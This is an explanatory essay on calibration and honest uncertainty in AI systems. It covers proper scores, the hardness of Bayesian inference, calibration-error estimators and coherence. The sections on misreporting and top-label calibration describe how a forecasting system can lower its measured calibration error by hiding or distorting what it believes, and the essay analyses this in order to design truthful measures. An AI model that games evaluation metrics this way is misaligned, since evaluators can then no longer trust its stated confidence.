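# Calibration and honest uncertainty in AI systems that reason with approximate probabilities

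## What a stated probability claims, and why systems approximate

Many AI systems output probabilities. A weather model gives a 70% chance of rain, a diagnostic program gives a 5% chance that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and a language model, if the user asks, gives a figure for how likely its answer is to be right. Such a system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 80% of the events to which it assigns 80% happen. Probability theory gives a rule for calculating these probabilities, but following it exactly takes too much computation in most models of interest. Engineers therefore approximate, and many approximations change the amount of uncertainty in the result.

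### Calibration, resolution and overconfidence

A single forecast is almost impossible to fault. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still be sound, because one in five such days should be dry. Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds, and it describes a long run of forecasts.

Suppose it rains in a town on 90 days out of 300. One forecaster uses an almanac and announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster uses a barometer. She announces 80% on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy, and 5% on the other 200, of which 10 are rainy. Her forecasts are also calibrated, but unlike his, they have resolution, meaning that they separate cases in which the event is common from cases in which it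 is rare.

Now suppose a second forecaster reads the same barometer but announces 95% when the first forecaster announces 80%, and 1% when she announces 5%. His forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones just as well as hers, but it rains on only 80% of his 95% days and on 5% of his 1% days. He is overconfident, meaning that he states less uncertainty than his errors warrant. Overconfident probabilities for yes-or-no events are too close to 0 or 1, and overconfident intervals for quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, are too narrow and miss the true value too often.

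### Scores that reward stating one's real belief

Comparing forecasters requires a score that does not reward them for misstating their beliefs. The two most widely used are the Brier score and the log score. If p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the Brier score is the squared difference, (p − y)². The log score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both.

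Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. If she states 70%, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and if she hedges down to 50%, it is also 0.25. Someone who believes q and states p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and the second term is zero only when p = q. The expected log score is also lowest when p = q. In this example, it is 0.61 for stating 70% and 0.76 for stating 90%. Unlike the Brier score, the log score has no maximum penalty, so a forecaster who states 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Stating p instead of q raises the expected log score by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

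A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. One example is the absolute gap |p − y| between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.42 if she states 70% and 0.30 if she states 100%, so the score rewards her for claiming certainty she doesn't have.

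The forecasters in the rainy town come out as follows.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac | 30% always | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Barometer | 80% or 5% | 0.085 | 0.299 |
| Bold | 95% or 1% | 0.094 | 0.373 |

The bold forecaster gets a much better Brier score than the almanac, although the almanac is calibrated and he is not. The score has three parts that explain this. The first is the score for always stating the base rate, which is 0.21 for every forecaster. The second is resolution, the average squared distance between the frequency of rain in each group of days and the base rate. It lowers the scores of the two forecasters who read the barometer by 0.125. The third is miscalibration, the average squared distance between the stated probability and how often it rains, which raises the bold forecaster's score by about 0.009. So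 a good score does not by itself show calibration, and estimating miscalibration from a limited record has its own problems.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The standard way to obtain these probabilities is Bayes' rule. Suppose that 10% of the pumps in a plant have a worn bearing, and that a vibration alarm goes off for 90% of the worn pumps and 20% of the good ones. The 10% is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. The 90% and 20% are likelihoods, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. When the alarm goes off, "worn and alarm" has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and "good and alarm" has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The posterior, the probability that the bearing is worn given the alarm, is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third. If a second alarm, independent of the first given the state of the bearing, also goes off, the same calculation starting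 from one third gives 69%.

With little data, the estimated probability depends mostly on the prior. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) consider an unknown frequency of success after a single, successful trial. A prior concentrated on the frequencies 0 and 1 pushes the probability of another success towards 100%, while a flat prior, which treats all frequencies as equally likely, gives two thirds. With the flat prior, the probability that the next trial succeeds after S successes in N trials is (S + 1)/(N + 2).

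Exact posteriors are calibrated on average if the data really come from the assumed model, which makes them the natural target for other methods. Of 1,000 pumps, 270 set off the first alarm and 90 of those are worn, which matches the stated probability of one third. Of the 730 that don't set it off, 10 are worn, which matches the posterior of 1.4%. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (Cockayne, Graham and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version. If we draw a true parameter from the prior and then draw data from the model with that parameter, the two together are a draw from their joint distribution. Once the data are fixed, the parameter is therefore, by definition, a draw from the posterior. An interval to which the posterior assigns 90% will then contain the true parameter in 90% of such repetitions.

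This guarantee holds only on average over the prior, not for each state of the world. The 100 pumps that are worn, for example, all get a probability of 33% or 1.4%, which is too low. The guarantee also holds for procedures that discard information. Cockayne and colleagues point out that a procedure which ignores the data and returns the prior, like the almanac forecaster, is calibrated in their sense, and so is exact inference from a summary of the data. An engineer who looks at only one of two working alarms stays calibrated but loses resolution. Cockayne and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can break if the model is even slightly misspecified, meaning wrong about how the data arise.

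### Why exact inference is out of reach in general

The sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule has two terms when there are two hypotheses, about a billion when there are 30 unknown yes-or-no variables, and about 10³⁰ when there are 100. Structure among the variables may make the sum manageable. In a belief network, also called a Bayesian network, arrows run to each variable from the variables it directly depends on, called its parents, and the network stores only each variable's probabilities given its parents. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each needs no more than 800 stored numbers, but calculating probabilities from it can still take an enormous amount of computation.

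Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows as a polynomial in the problem's size. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated quickly into it, so a fast general method for solving it would solve all of them quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

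In *Lecture notes*, on the complexity of Bayesian networks, Kwisthout and de Campos translate a logical formula into a network. Each variable becomes a fair coin, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node whose probability table is that operator's truth table. The probability that the top node is true then equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, for n variables. In their example, "not (x₁ or x₂), or not x₃", five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the probability is 5/8. Anyone who can compute such probabilities exactly can count the satisfying assignments of any formula, which looks even harder than finding one. *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, also by Kwisthout and de Campos, lists a simple case in which even deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold is intractable. The network has two layers, with fair coins on top and "or"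 nodes below, and there are no observations.

Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that inference in Bayesian networks remains hard in general even when a small error is allowed. A program that always prints 0.5, whatever the network, is never off by more than 0.5. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* presents the result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any smaller fixed error for every network with evidence. The proof needs only one observed variable and three parents per node. Huggins's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013) explains that a fast randomised algorithm that succeeds with high probability would have consequences that complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP.

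Evidence makes approximation hard. Without it, one can simulate the network from parents to children and count how often the event occurs. Two thousand simulations put the estimate within 0.05 of the truth with at least 95% probability, however large the network. With evidence, the simplest method discards every simulation that doesn't match the observations. If the observations had a prior probability of one in a million, keeping 2,000 simulations would require running about two billion. Rare events are hard to estimate even without evidence, because an error of 0.05 is too large to be useful when the probability is 0.0001. Kwisthout notes that guaranteeing a small error relative to the probability itself is also NP-hard. Such a guarantee would reveal whether the probability is exactly zero, which again would decide satisfiability.

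Passing messages along the arrows gives exact answers in polynomial time if the arrows form no loops, even when their direction is ignored, and each variable has few parents. More generally, the difficulty of exact inference depends on treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree and sets the size of the largest group of variables that the standard exact algorithm must handle together. With binary variables, a treewidth of 10 means tables of about 2,000 entries, and a treewidth of 60 means tables of about 2 × 10¹⁸. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, show that, under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can be fast when treewidth is large. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that approximation by sampling is efficient when there are few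 observed variables and no variable's probabilities change too sharply with the values of its parents. Huggins concludes that near-certain links are the main problem, since they make it possible to build a logic puzzle inside a network.

These worst-case results do not show that any particular network is hard, and people use belief networks every day. But the results rule out a general guarantee of accuracy, so an approximate answer usually comes with no bound on its error, and someone has to check it. Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution over their weights rather than using single values, also need approximation in practice. Their exact predictions require an integral with as many dimensions as there are weights, so builders average over a modest number of sampled networks instead.

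### Three gaps between the world and the report

The calibration guarantee applies only if the model is correct, the calculation is exact, and nobody changes the result before it is stated. If any of these three conditions fails, the stated probability may be miscalibrated.

The first source of error is a mismatch between the model and the world. Suppose both alarms on the pump read the same sensor, so the second merely repeats the first. A model that treats them as independent gives a 69% probability of wear after two alarms, but only a third of such pumps are worn. The arithmetic is correct, so more computing would only produce the same wrong answer to more decimal places. Correcting it would take better data or a better model. Such mismatches tend to appear in cases unlike those the builders had in mind. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six classification methods on artificial data and found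 all six well calibrated, but the four based on deep learning did not consistently become less certain far from the training examples.

The approximation error is the difference between the exact posterior and the computed one. A program that estimates the 69% from 30 random draws will typically miss by about eight percentage points. More computing reduces this error, at least when it comes from too few draws rather than from a built-in simplification. Computed probabilities can also be incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could have produced all of them.

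The last gap is between what the system computes and what it reports. A vendor might show 40% instead of the computed figure because worried customers cancel contracts. The two can also differ without anyone deciding that they should. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training on human feedback explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. Their plan for a "Scientist AI", a system built to predict and not to pursue goals, has separate symbols for the true distribution, the exact posterior, the predictor's estimate of that posterior and the output users see.

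Errors in different gaps can cancel. Suppose a programmer leaves out the second alarm to save time. The program now gives 33%, which is 36 points off the model's posterior but exactly right, because the skipped alarm added no information. A record of outcomes would show good calibration, but not how far the computation departs from the model. If the second alarm had its own sensor, the same program would be ignoring useful evidence.

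### What makes a report honest

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", with outputs that depend on the prior, the model class and the data, and not on the answer's consequences. By their definition, an honest predictor can still be mistaken because of a wrong model, thin data or limited computing. For judging approximate systems, it is more useful to word this slightly differently and call a report honest when it matches what the system's evidence and computation support, includes the computation's error, and is not skewed to influence the reader.

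A stated probability should include the error of the computation, which is easy to forget. Suppose a pump's single alarm is silent, the exact posterior probability of a worn bearing is 1.4%, and a program estimates it from 30 draws. About two times in three, none of the draws contains a worn bearing. Reporting 0% would then imply a certainty that 30 draws cannot support, and would receive an infinitely bad log score the first time a pump with a silent alarm had a worn bearing. Treating the unknown posterior probability as a frequency with a flat prior gives (0 + 1)/(30 + 2), or about 3%. This is cruder than the exact 1.4%, but it accounts for the uncertainty from using only 30 draws.

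A report can be honest in this sense and still be wrong. If the engineer does not know that the two alarms share a sensor, and she correctly computes 69% and reports it, her report is honest, even though two thirds of the pumps she flags this way will have nothing wrong with them.

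## Measuring calibration against outcomes

If the engineer with two alarms inspected the pumps she had rated 69% likely to have worn bearings, she would find that fewer than 69% of them did. Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes is easy when a system repeats one number, but harder when it states hundreds of different ones, each only a few times.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

The evaluator first chooses the event that the system will forecast. For a system that answers questions, the event might be that the answer matches the key, and she should decide how to count partly right answers before she sees any results. She then collects forecasts and outcomes for cases that nobody used to train or adjust the system, drawn from the same mix of cases that it will meet in use. She needs the outcome of every case, because if doctors follow up only the scans that a program flagged, nobody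 learns how many tumours it missed. The cases should also be independent, since five answers to each of 200 questions carry less information than answers to 1,000 different questions.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions. It gives a probability of 0.95 for 600 of its answers, of which 510 are right, and 0.60 for the other 400, of which 260 are right. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability, so a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.95 is at 0.85, below the diagonal, and the point for 0.60 is at 0.65, above it. The system is therefore overconfident in its 0.95 answers and slightly underconfident in its 0.60 answers.

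Most systems state many different probabilities, so the evaluator groups them into bins, such as all forecasts between 0.9 and 1. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) advises placing each bin's marker on a calibration plot at the bin's mean forecast rather than at its centre. If every forecast in the top bin were 0.99 and 99% of the events happened, a marker at 0.95 would wrongly suggest underconfidence.

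Each marker also needs an error bar. The standard error of a frequency f among n cases is √(f(1 − f)/n), which is 0.015 for the 510 out of 600 and 0.024 for the 260 out of 400. Intervals of two standard errors either side run from roughly 0.82 to 0.88 and from 0.60 to 0.70. The overconfidence at 0.95 is therefore almost certainly real, but the underconfidence at 0.60 could just about be due to chance.

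### Computing the error and its interval

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in the diagram, weighting each by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |mean forecast in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so the stated probabilities are off by eight percentage points on average.

Evaluators usually use the bootstrap to compute an interval for the ECE. The evaluator draws 1,000 cases at random from her 1,000, with replacement, and recomputes the ECE. She repeats this a few thousand times and keeps the middle 95% of the results. In this example, the interval is about 0.055 to 0.105. Lane also describes consistency resampling, which resamples only the forecasts and then simulates each outcome from an estimated calibration curve. It works with smaller datasets, but its results depend on the estimated curve.

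The evaluator can also estimate the ECE of a perfectly calibrated system by simulating outcomes with 0.95 and 0.60 as the true frequencies. The simulated ECE averages 0.012 and exceeds 0.03 in only about one run in a hundred, so chance does not explain 0.08. But with enough data, such a test will reject nearly any real system, as Lane warns, because none is perfectly calibrated. The size of the error and its interval are therefore more useful than the test result.

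### Splitting the Brier score

The ECE leaves out resolution, which is why it can even fall as a compressed model collapses. The Brier score includes both. For the 1,000 answers it is 0.1745, and it splits into the same three parts as the rain forecasters' scores:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.77 × 0.23 | 0.1771 |
| Minus resolution | 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.77)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.77)² | 0.0096 |
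| Plus miscalibration | 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.85)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.65)² | 0.0070 |

The system gets 77% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.1771 by stating 0.77 every time. Its actual forecasts score only slightly better. Replacing 0.95 with 0.85 and 0.60 with 0.65 would remove the miscalibration and lower the score to 0.1675. Changing these two numbers cannot improve the resolution, though, because that depends on how well the system distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

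The split is exact when all forecasts in a bin are identical. If a bin mixes forecasts of 0.91 and 0.99, the three parts no longer add up exactly, and the variation inside the bin accounts for the difference.

### How binned ECE misleads

Binned ECE is biased upwards because it averages absolute gaps, so chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster states 0.8 fifty times, the number of events will rarely be exactly 40, and the expected gap between 0.8 and the observed frequency is about 0.045. The bias grows as the same forecasts are split into more bins. For 1,000 perfectly calibrated forecasts, all close to 0.8, the expected ECE is about 0.01 with one bin, 0.045 with 20 bins of 50, and 0.10 with 100 bins of 10.

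Bins that are too wide cause the opposite problem. If the evaluator put all 1,000 answers in the example into one bin, from 0.5 to 1, the mean forecast would be 0.81 and the observed frequency 0.77. The ECE would be 0.04, half its former value, because the overconfidence at 0.95 and the underconfidence at 0.60 partly cancel. An evaluator who can choose the bins after seeing the data can therefore raise or lower the ECE substantially.

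More data would remove the bias, but even with unlimited data, a small change in forecasts can cause a large change in ECE. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two equally common cases, the first always having outcome 0 and the second always having outcome 1. A forecaster who states 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If she instead states 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second, her forecasts are slightly more accurate, but the ECE jumps to 0.49. Whether binned ECE shows this jump depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, 0.5 lies in the middle of a bin, so both forecasts fall into it and the ECE stays at 0. With an even number, a bin boundary at 0.5 separates them and the ECE is 0.49.

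Neural networks rarely output exactly the same probability twice, so without bins the evaluator would usually have only one outcome per forecast and no frequency to compare it with. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that estimating the unbinned ECE can require a number of cases that grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is impractical for images or text.

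### Debiased and held-out estimates

One remedy for the upward bias is to subtract the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. This is easiest with squared gaps. If a bin has n cases and an observed frequency f, chance adds f(1 − f)/(n − 1) to the squared gap on average, and the debiased estimate subtracts this amount. In the example, this lowers the estimated miscalibration from 0.0070 to 0.0066. For the perfect forecaster with fifty forecasts of 0.8, the debiased estimate averages zero, although a single estimate may be negative.

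Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measure miscalibration without bins. They use the fact that miscalibration equals the improvement in score that the best possible recalibration would bring. In the example, recalibrating lowered the Brier score by exactly 0.0070. Berta and colleagues found other scores for which this improvement equals the absolute gap.

The method works like a series of bets. A learning algorithm uses four fifths of the cases to estimate whether each stated probability is too high or too low, and these estimates determine the bets on the remaining fifth. A "too high" bet on a forecast p wins p if the event doesn't happen and loses 1 − p if it does. A "too low" bet wins 1 − p if the event happens and loses p if it doesn't. The process repeats until each fifth has been held out once, and the average winnings are the estimate of the calibration error. In the example,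 betting "too high" at 0.95 wins 0.10 per case on average and betting "too low" at 0.60 wins 0.05, which gives 0.08 again. If the algorithm got the direction at 0.60 wrong, the estimate would fall to 0.04. Wrong directions can only lower the expected winnings, and no bet wins on average against a calibrated forecaster, so the expected estimate is never above the true error. Splitting the winnings by direction also shows how much of the error is overconfidence, here 0.06 of the 0.08.

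To test the method on classifiers with known calibration errors, Berta and colleagues took the forecasts of 176 real yes-or-no classifiers, fitted a separate model to the relation between forecasts and outcomes, and drew new outcomes from that model. Most estimators of absolute calibration error that were fitted to the same cases they evaluated overestimated it in 69% to 98% of the trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true absolute error.

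For yes-or-no events, the case for switching is weaker than these figures suggest. Plain ECE with 15 equal-size bins was statistically tied with standard V-ECE in accuracy, and older estimators were better at ranking classifiers by absolute error. Many of the classifiers were nearly calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the test covers large errors less well. Berta and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimator is impossible even in the simplest setting. V-ECE tends to underestimate the error, while binned ECE tends to overestimate it, so an evaluator can report both.

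### Distance to calibration and smooth calibration error

None of these estimators removes the jump from 0 to 0.49, because the jump is a property of ECE itself. Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring the distance to calibration instead, which is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. For the forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, the distance is 0.01, because moving both to 0.5 achieves this.

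The distance can depend on facts that aren't in the forecasts and outcomes. In the example of the 1,000 answers, changing 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.60 to 0.65 moves the forecasts by an average of 0.08. But suppose 33 of the 90 wrong answers at 0.95 have something in common, such as being about dates. Then the system could state 0.60 for those 33 and 0.90 for the other 567, leaving the 400 forecasts of 0.60 unchanged. Now 510 of the 567 answers at 0.90 are right, and 260 of the 433 at 0.60, so both groups are calibrated. The average change is only 0.04, which is the smallest possible because the mean forecast has to drop from 0.81 to 0.77.

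The lower and upper distances are the smallest and largest distances compatible with the forecasts and outcomes, here 0.04 and 0.08. The gap between them can be much wider. Gopalan and Hu construct a case in which no measure based only on forecasts and outcomes can distinguish a distance of 0.1 from one below 0.02.

The smooth calibration error estimates the lower distance. It is the largest possible average of w(p) × (y − p), where p is the forecast, y is the outcome and w(p) is a weight between −1 and 1. If the weights could vary freely, this maximum would be the ECE. In the example, a weight of −1 at 0.95 and +1 at 0.60 gives 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The smooth error also requires that any two weights differ by no more than their forecasts do. Since 0.95 and 0.60 are 0.35 apart, the best weights are −1 and −0.65, and the smooth error is 0.06 − 0.013 = 0.047. For forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51,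 the weights can differ by only 0.02, so the smooth error is 0.005.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that these quantities bound one another:

½ × smooth error ≤ lower distance ≤ 2 × smooth error

lower distance ≤ true distance ≤ upper distance ≤ 4 × √(lower distance)

In the example, the smooth error of 0.047 implies a lower distance between 0.024 and 0.094, and the actual value is 0.04. The square-root bound is of little use here because it only limits the upper distance to 0.8. Binned ECE offers an easier guarantee for people who want to keep their bins, since the true distance is at most the ECE plus the width of the widest bin. With ten bins of width 0.1, an ECE of 0.08 means the forecasts are within 0.18 of calibration.

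For practical work, Błasiok and colleagues recommend a related measure, the Laplace kernel calibration error, which takes one line of code. It is the square root of the average, over all pairs of cases i and j, of (y_i − p_i)(y_j − p_j) × e^(−|p_i − p_j|). In the example it is 0.048. They also prove that the same measure with the more familiar Gaussian kernel can miss substantial miscalibration.

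The smooth error is also easier to estimate than ECE. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) cites the result that its value on n test cases is typically within a constant times 1/√n of the true value, however many different probabilities the system outputs. The weights can be found by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The paper also bounds how much recalibrating the forecasts with a smooth correction could lower the Brier score. The reduction is at least the square of the smooth error and at most twice the smooth error.

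A low smooth error does not guarantee that forecasts are safe to act on. A user who takes forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 at face value treats both cases as coip flips, although the outcome can be predicted from which number is given. Gopalan and Hu describe the calibration decision loss, which is the most that any user can lose by trusting the forecasts, compared with the best use of the same forecasts. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, this loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. The ECE in this example is 0.49, so a user who trusts the forecasts can lose at least 0.24. The high ECE looked absurd as a measure of distance, but it correctly indicates that trusting these forecasts can lead to a large loss.

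Suppose that, for the 1,000 answers, checking one costs $1 and acting on a wrong one costs $10. A user who trusts the system should accept answers at 0.95 unchecked, because the expected cost of each is $0.50, less than the cost of checking it. But 90 of the 600 answers at 0.95 are wrong, so accepting them all costs her $900, which is $300 more than checking them would have cost.

### Lowering the measured error by misreporting

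Unlike proper scores, most calibration measures can reward a forecaster for misstating what it believes. If the system in the example had stated its mean forecast, 0.81, for every answer, its ECE would have been 0.04 instead of 0.08. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every forecast with the mean forecast never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes, for ECE, the smooth calibration error and the other calibration measures then known.

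A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes get a lower measured ECE by hiding them. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states them exactly never repeats a number, so without bins each forecast is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the measured ECE averages 0.48. A forecaster who always states 0.5 gets about 0.013 with 1,000 cases. Ten equal-width bins reduce the truthful forecaster's error to about 0.025, still about twice that of the forecaster who always states 0.5. A developer who tunes a model to lower its ECE pushes it in the same direction, even without intending any deception.

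Hartline and colleagues construct a measure that removes this incentive, the averaged two-bin calibration error. It splits the forecasts at a random point q between 0 and 1, adds up forecast minus outcome on each side, squares the two sums, and divides the total of the squares by the square of the number of cases. The error is the average of this value over all q. In the example, a cut between 0.60 and 0.95 gives sums of −20 and 60, so the value is (400 + 3,600)/1,000² = 0.004. Any other cut leaves all the answers on one side, with a sum of 40 and a value of 0.0016. Cuts between 0.60 and 0.95 make up 35% of the range, so the average is 0.0024. Because the measure uses squares, its square root, 0.049, should be compared with the smooth error of 0.047.

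The expected value of this measure has two parts. The first is its value when the true probabilities replace the outcomes, which is zero for a truthful forecaster. The second is noise, equal to Σp(1 − p) divided by the square of the number of cases, where p is the true probability of each case. The forecasts do not affect this noise. Ordinary binned errors divide by the number of cases in each bin, so their noise grows with the number of bins in use, and a forecaster can reduce it by pooling its forecasts into fewer bins.

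However, the incentive is weak. With 1,000 cases and true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected error is 0.00024 for the truthful forecaster and 0.00025 for one who always states 0.5. This difference is much smaller than the variation due to chance in any one evaluation. The Brier score separates them by the same proportion, 0.241 against 0.25, but with far less noise. A proper score is therefore still the better choice for rewarding good forecasting. A truthful measure is useful when the evaluator wants a number for calibration alone and expects people to optimise it.

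A truthful calibration measure may also rank models more consistently. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, compared versions of a small image classifier trained on different subsets of the data. With the usual ECE, the relation between calibration and predictive quality reversed when they increased the number of bins from 5 to 2,000. With their truthful errors, it stayed the same. They explain this with a theorem that, of two calibrated forecasters, the more informative one never has a larger expected error under a truthful measure. Their plots come from one architecture and one set of images, so the evidence for the theorem is much stronger than the evidence for its practical importance.

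### Events with more than two outcomes

Top-label calibration, the version that papers most often report, checks only whether the most likely answer is right as often as its probability implies, so it can miss errors in the other probabilities. Suppose a program sorts scans into benign, cyst and tumour, and gives every scan the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Of 100 scans, 70 are benign, 10 show cysts and 20 show tumours. The program has top-label calibration because benign is the right answer 70% of the time, but tumours are twice as common as predicted.

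Per-class calibration would detect it, because it compares the stated probability of each class, such as a tumour, with how often that class occurs. It can still miss errors that depend on the rest of the forecast. Suppose the program gives a tumour 10% on two equally common kinds of scan, those it considers probably benign and those it considers probably cysts. If 5% of the first kind and 15% of the second turn out to be tumours, the average is 10% and the tumour forecasts pass. Full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match the outcomes. Among scans with the forecast 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three outcomes must occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time.

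Full calibration is very hard to check by binning. Even if we round each probability to the nearest tenth and keep the sum at 1, there are 66 possible forecasts for three classes and 92,378 for ten. V-ECE works better because it needs no bins. In tests on 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, Berta and colleagues found it the most accurate of five estimators for all three kinds of error they tried. It typically recovered about 72% of the absolute error but only 30% of the squared error, so a low V-ECE estimate is weak evidence that a system with many classes is calibrated.

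Top-label calibration can also reward misreporting, because the forecaster chooses which event the evaluator will check. Suppose there are 100 classes, and the forecaster believes that two of them have a 50% chance each. It can instead name a class it knows to be wrong, with a stated confidence of just over 1%. Since that answer is always wrong, the stated confidence is close to the true rate of zero. With 1,000 such cases, this lowers the expected squared error from 0.00025 to 0.0001, even though that measure is truthful for yes-or-no events. Lu and colleagues restore truthfulness by adding the share of wrong top answers divided by the number of cases. The expected error is then 0.00075 for the honest forecaster and 0.0011 for the one that misreports.

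### Calibration within groups

Recalibration can make a system's confidence accurate on average but leave it badly wrong for some users. Suppose the system with 1,000 answers now states 0.85 for the 600 answers where it used to state 0.95, and 510 of them are right, as before. Suppose also that 100 of the 600 are about medicine, and only 60 of those are right, which leaves 450 right out of the other 500. The system is calibrated across the 600 answers, but it is 25 points overconfident about medicine and 5 points underconfident about everything else.

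Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease predictor that is calibrated for the population but not for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall error. They add that multicalibration over a rich collection of groups guarantees low loss, unlike calibration alone. Someone who always states the base rate would fail multicalibration if the collection included a group with a different rate.

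The evaluator has to choose the groups and needs enough cases in each. The standard error for the 100 medical answers is 0.05, more than three times the standard error for all 600 answers. If she checks 40 groups with tests that raise a false alarm 5% of the time, about two perfectly calibrated groups will look miscalibrated, so she should confirm any finding on new cases. When she has no groups in mind, she can look for them with the grouping diagram Lane describes, a reliability diagram that splits each bin into the two sets of cases whose accuracy differs most.

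### Which measure to use, and how many cases it needs

The standard error mostly determines how many cases are needed. Estimating how often events forecast at 0.8 occur, to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, takes about 250 cases. Getting within 0.02 takes about 1,500, and within 0.01 about 6,000. These numbers apply to each point on the reliability diagram and to each group separately.

| Purpose | Measure | Cases |
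|---|---|---|
| Find where a system is over- or underconfident | Reliability diagram with error bars | 250 per point for ±0.05; 1,500 for ±0.02 |
| State the average gap for a system with a few distinct probabilities | ECE on those values, with a bootstrap interval | 1,000 gave ±0.025 in the example |
| State the average gap for a system with many distinct probabilities | V-ECE, with equal-size-bin ECE beside it | Tests used about 900 to 10,000 |
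| Check closeness to calibration, without jumps | Smooth or Laplace kernel calibration error | Error shrinks as 1/√n: about 0.03 at 1,000 and 0.01 at 10,000, up to a constant |
| Set a calibration target that developers will optimise | Truthful calibration error | Four times as many to halve the error |
| Choose the better of two systems | Brier or log score on the same cases | 1,000 gave ±0.016 for one Brier score in the example |
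| Protect particular users | Reliability diagram or ECE within each group | The full number for every group |

Probabilities close to 0 or 1 need far more data to check than the table suggests. If a system states 99.9% and is right 300 times in a row, the true frequency could still be as low as 99%. It takes about 3,000 cases without a failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that the system fails no more than once in a thousand.

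## Checking that the probabilities agree with one another

Checking a stated probability of 99.9% against outcomes takes thousands of cases, and forecasts about the 2030s have no outcomes yet. But an evaluator can compare a system's answers to related questions straight away. If the system gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of a dry day, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whatever the weather turns out to be.

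### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Probabilities are coherent if a single distribution could have produced them all. The classical test of coherence treats each probability as a price. Someone who gives event A a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for $0.60, a ticket that pays $1 if A happens. Suppose she also gives "not A" a probability of 0.5. A bettor can then sell her both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so she loses $0.10 whether or not A happens. If her probabilities had added up to less than 1, the bettor would have bought both tickets from her instead. A set of bets that guarantees her a loss is called a Dutch book.

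The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists. One direction, that coherent probabilities allow no Dutch book, is easy to prove. If a single distribution produced all the prices, each ticket's expected payoff under that distribution equals its price. Any combination of bets then has an expected profit of zero, so it cannot lose money in every outcome.

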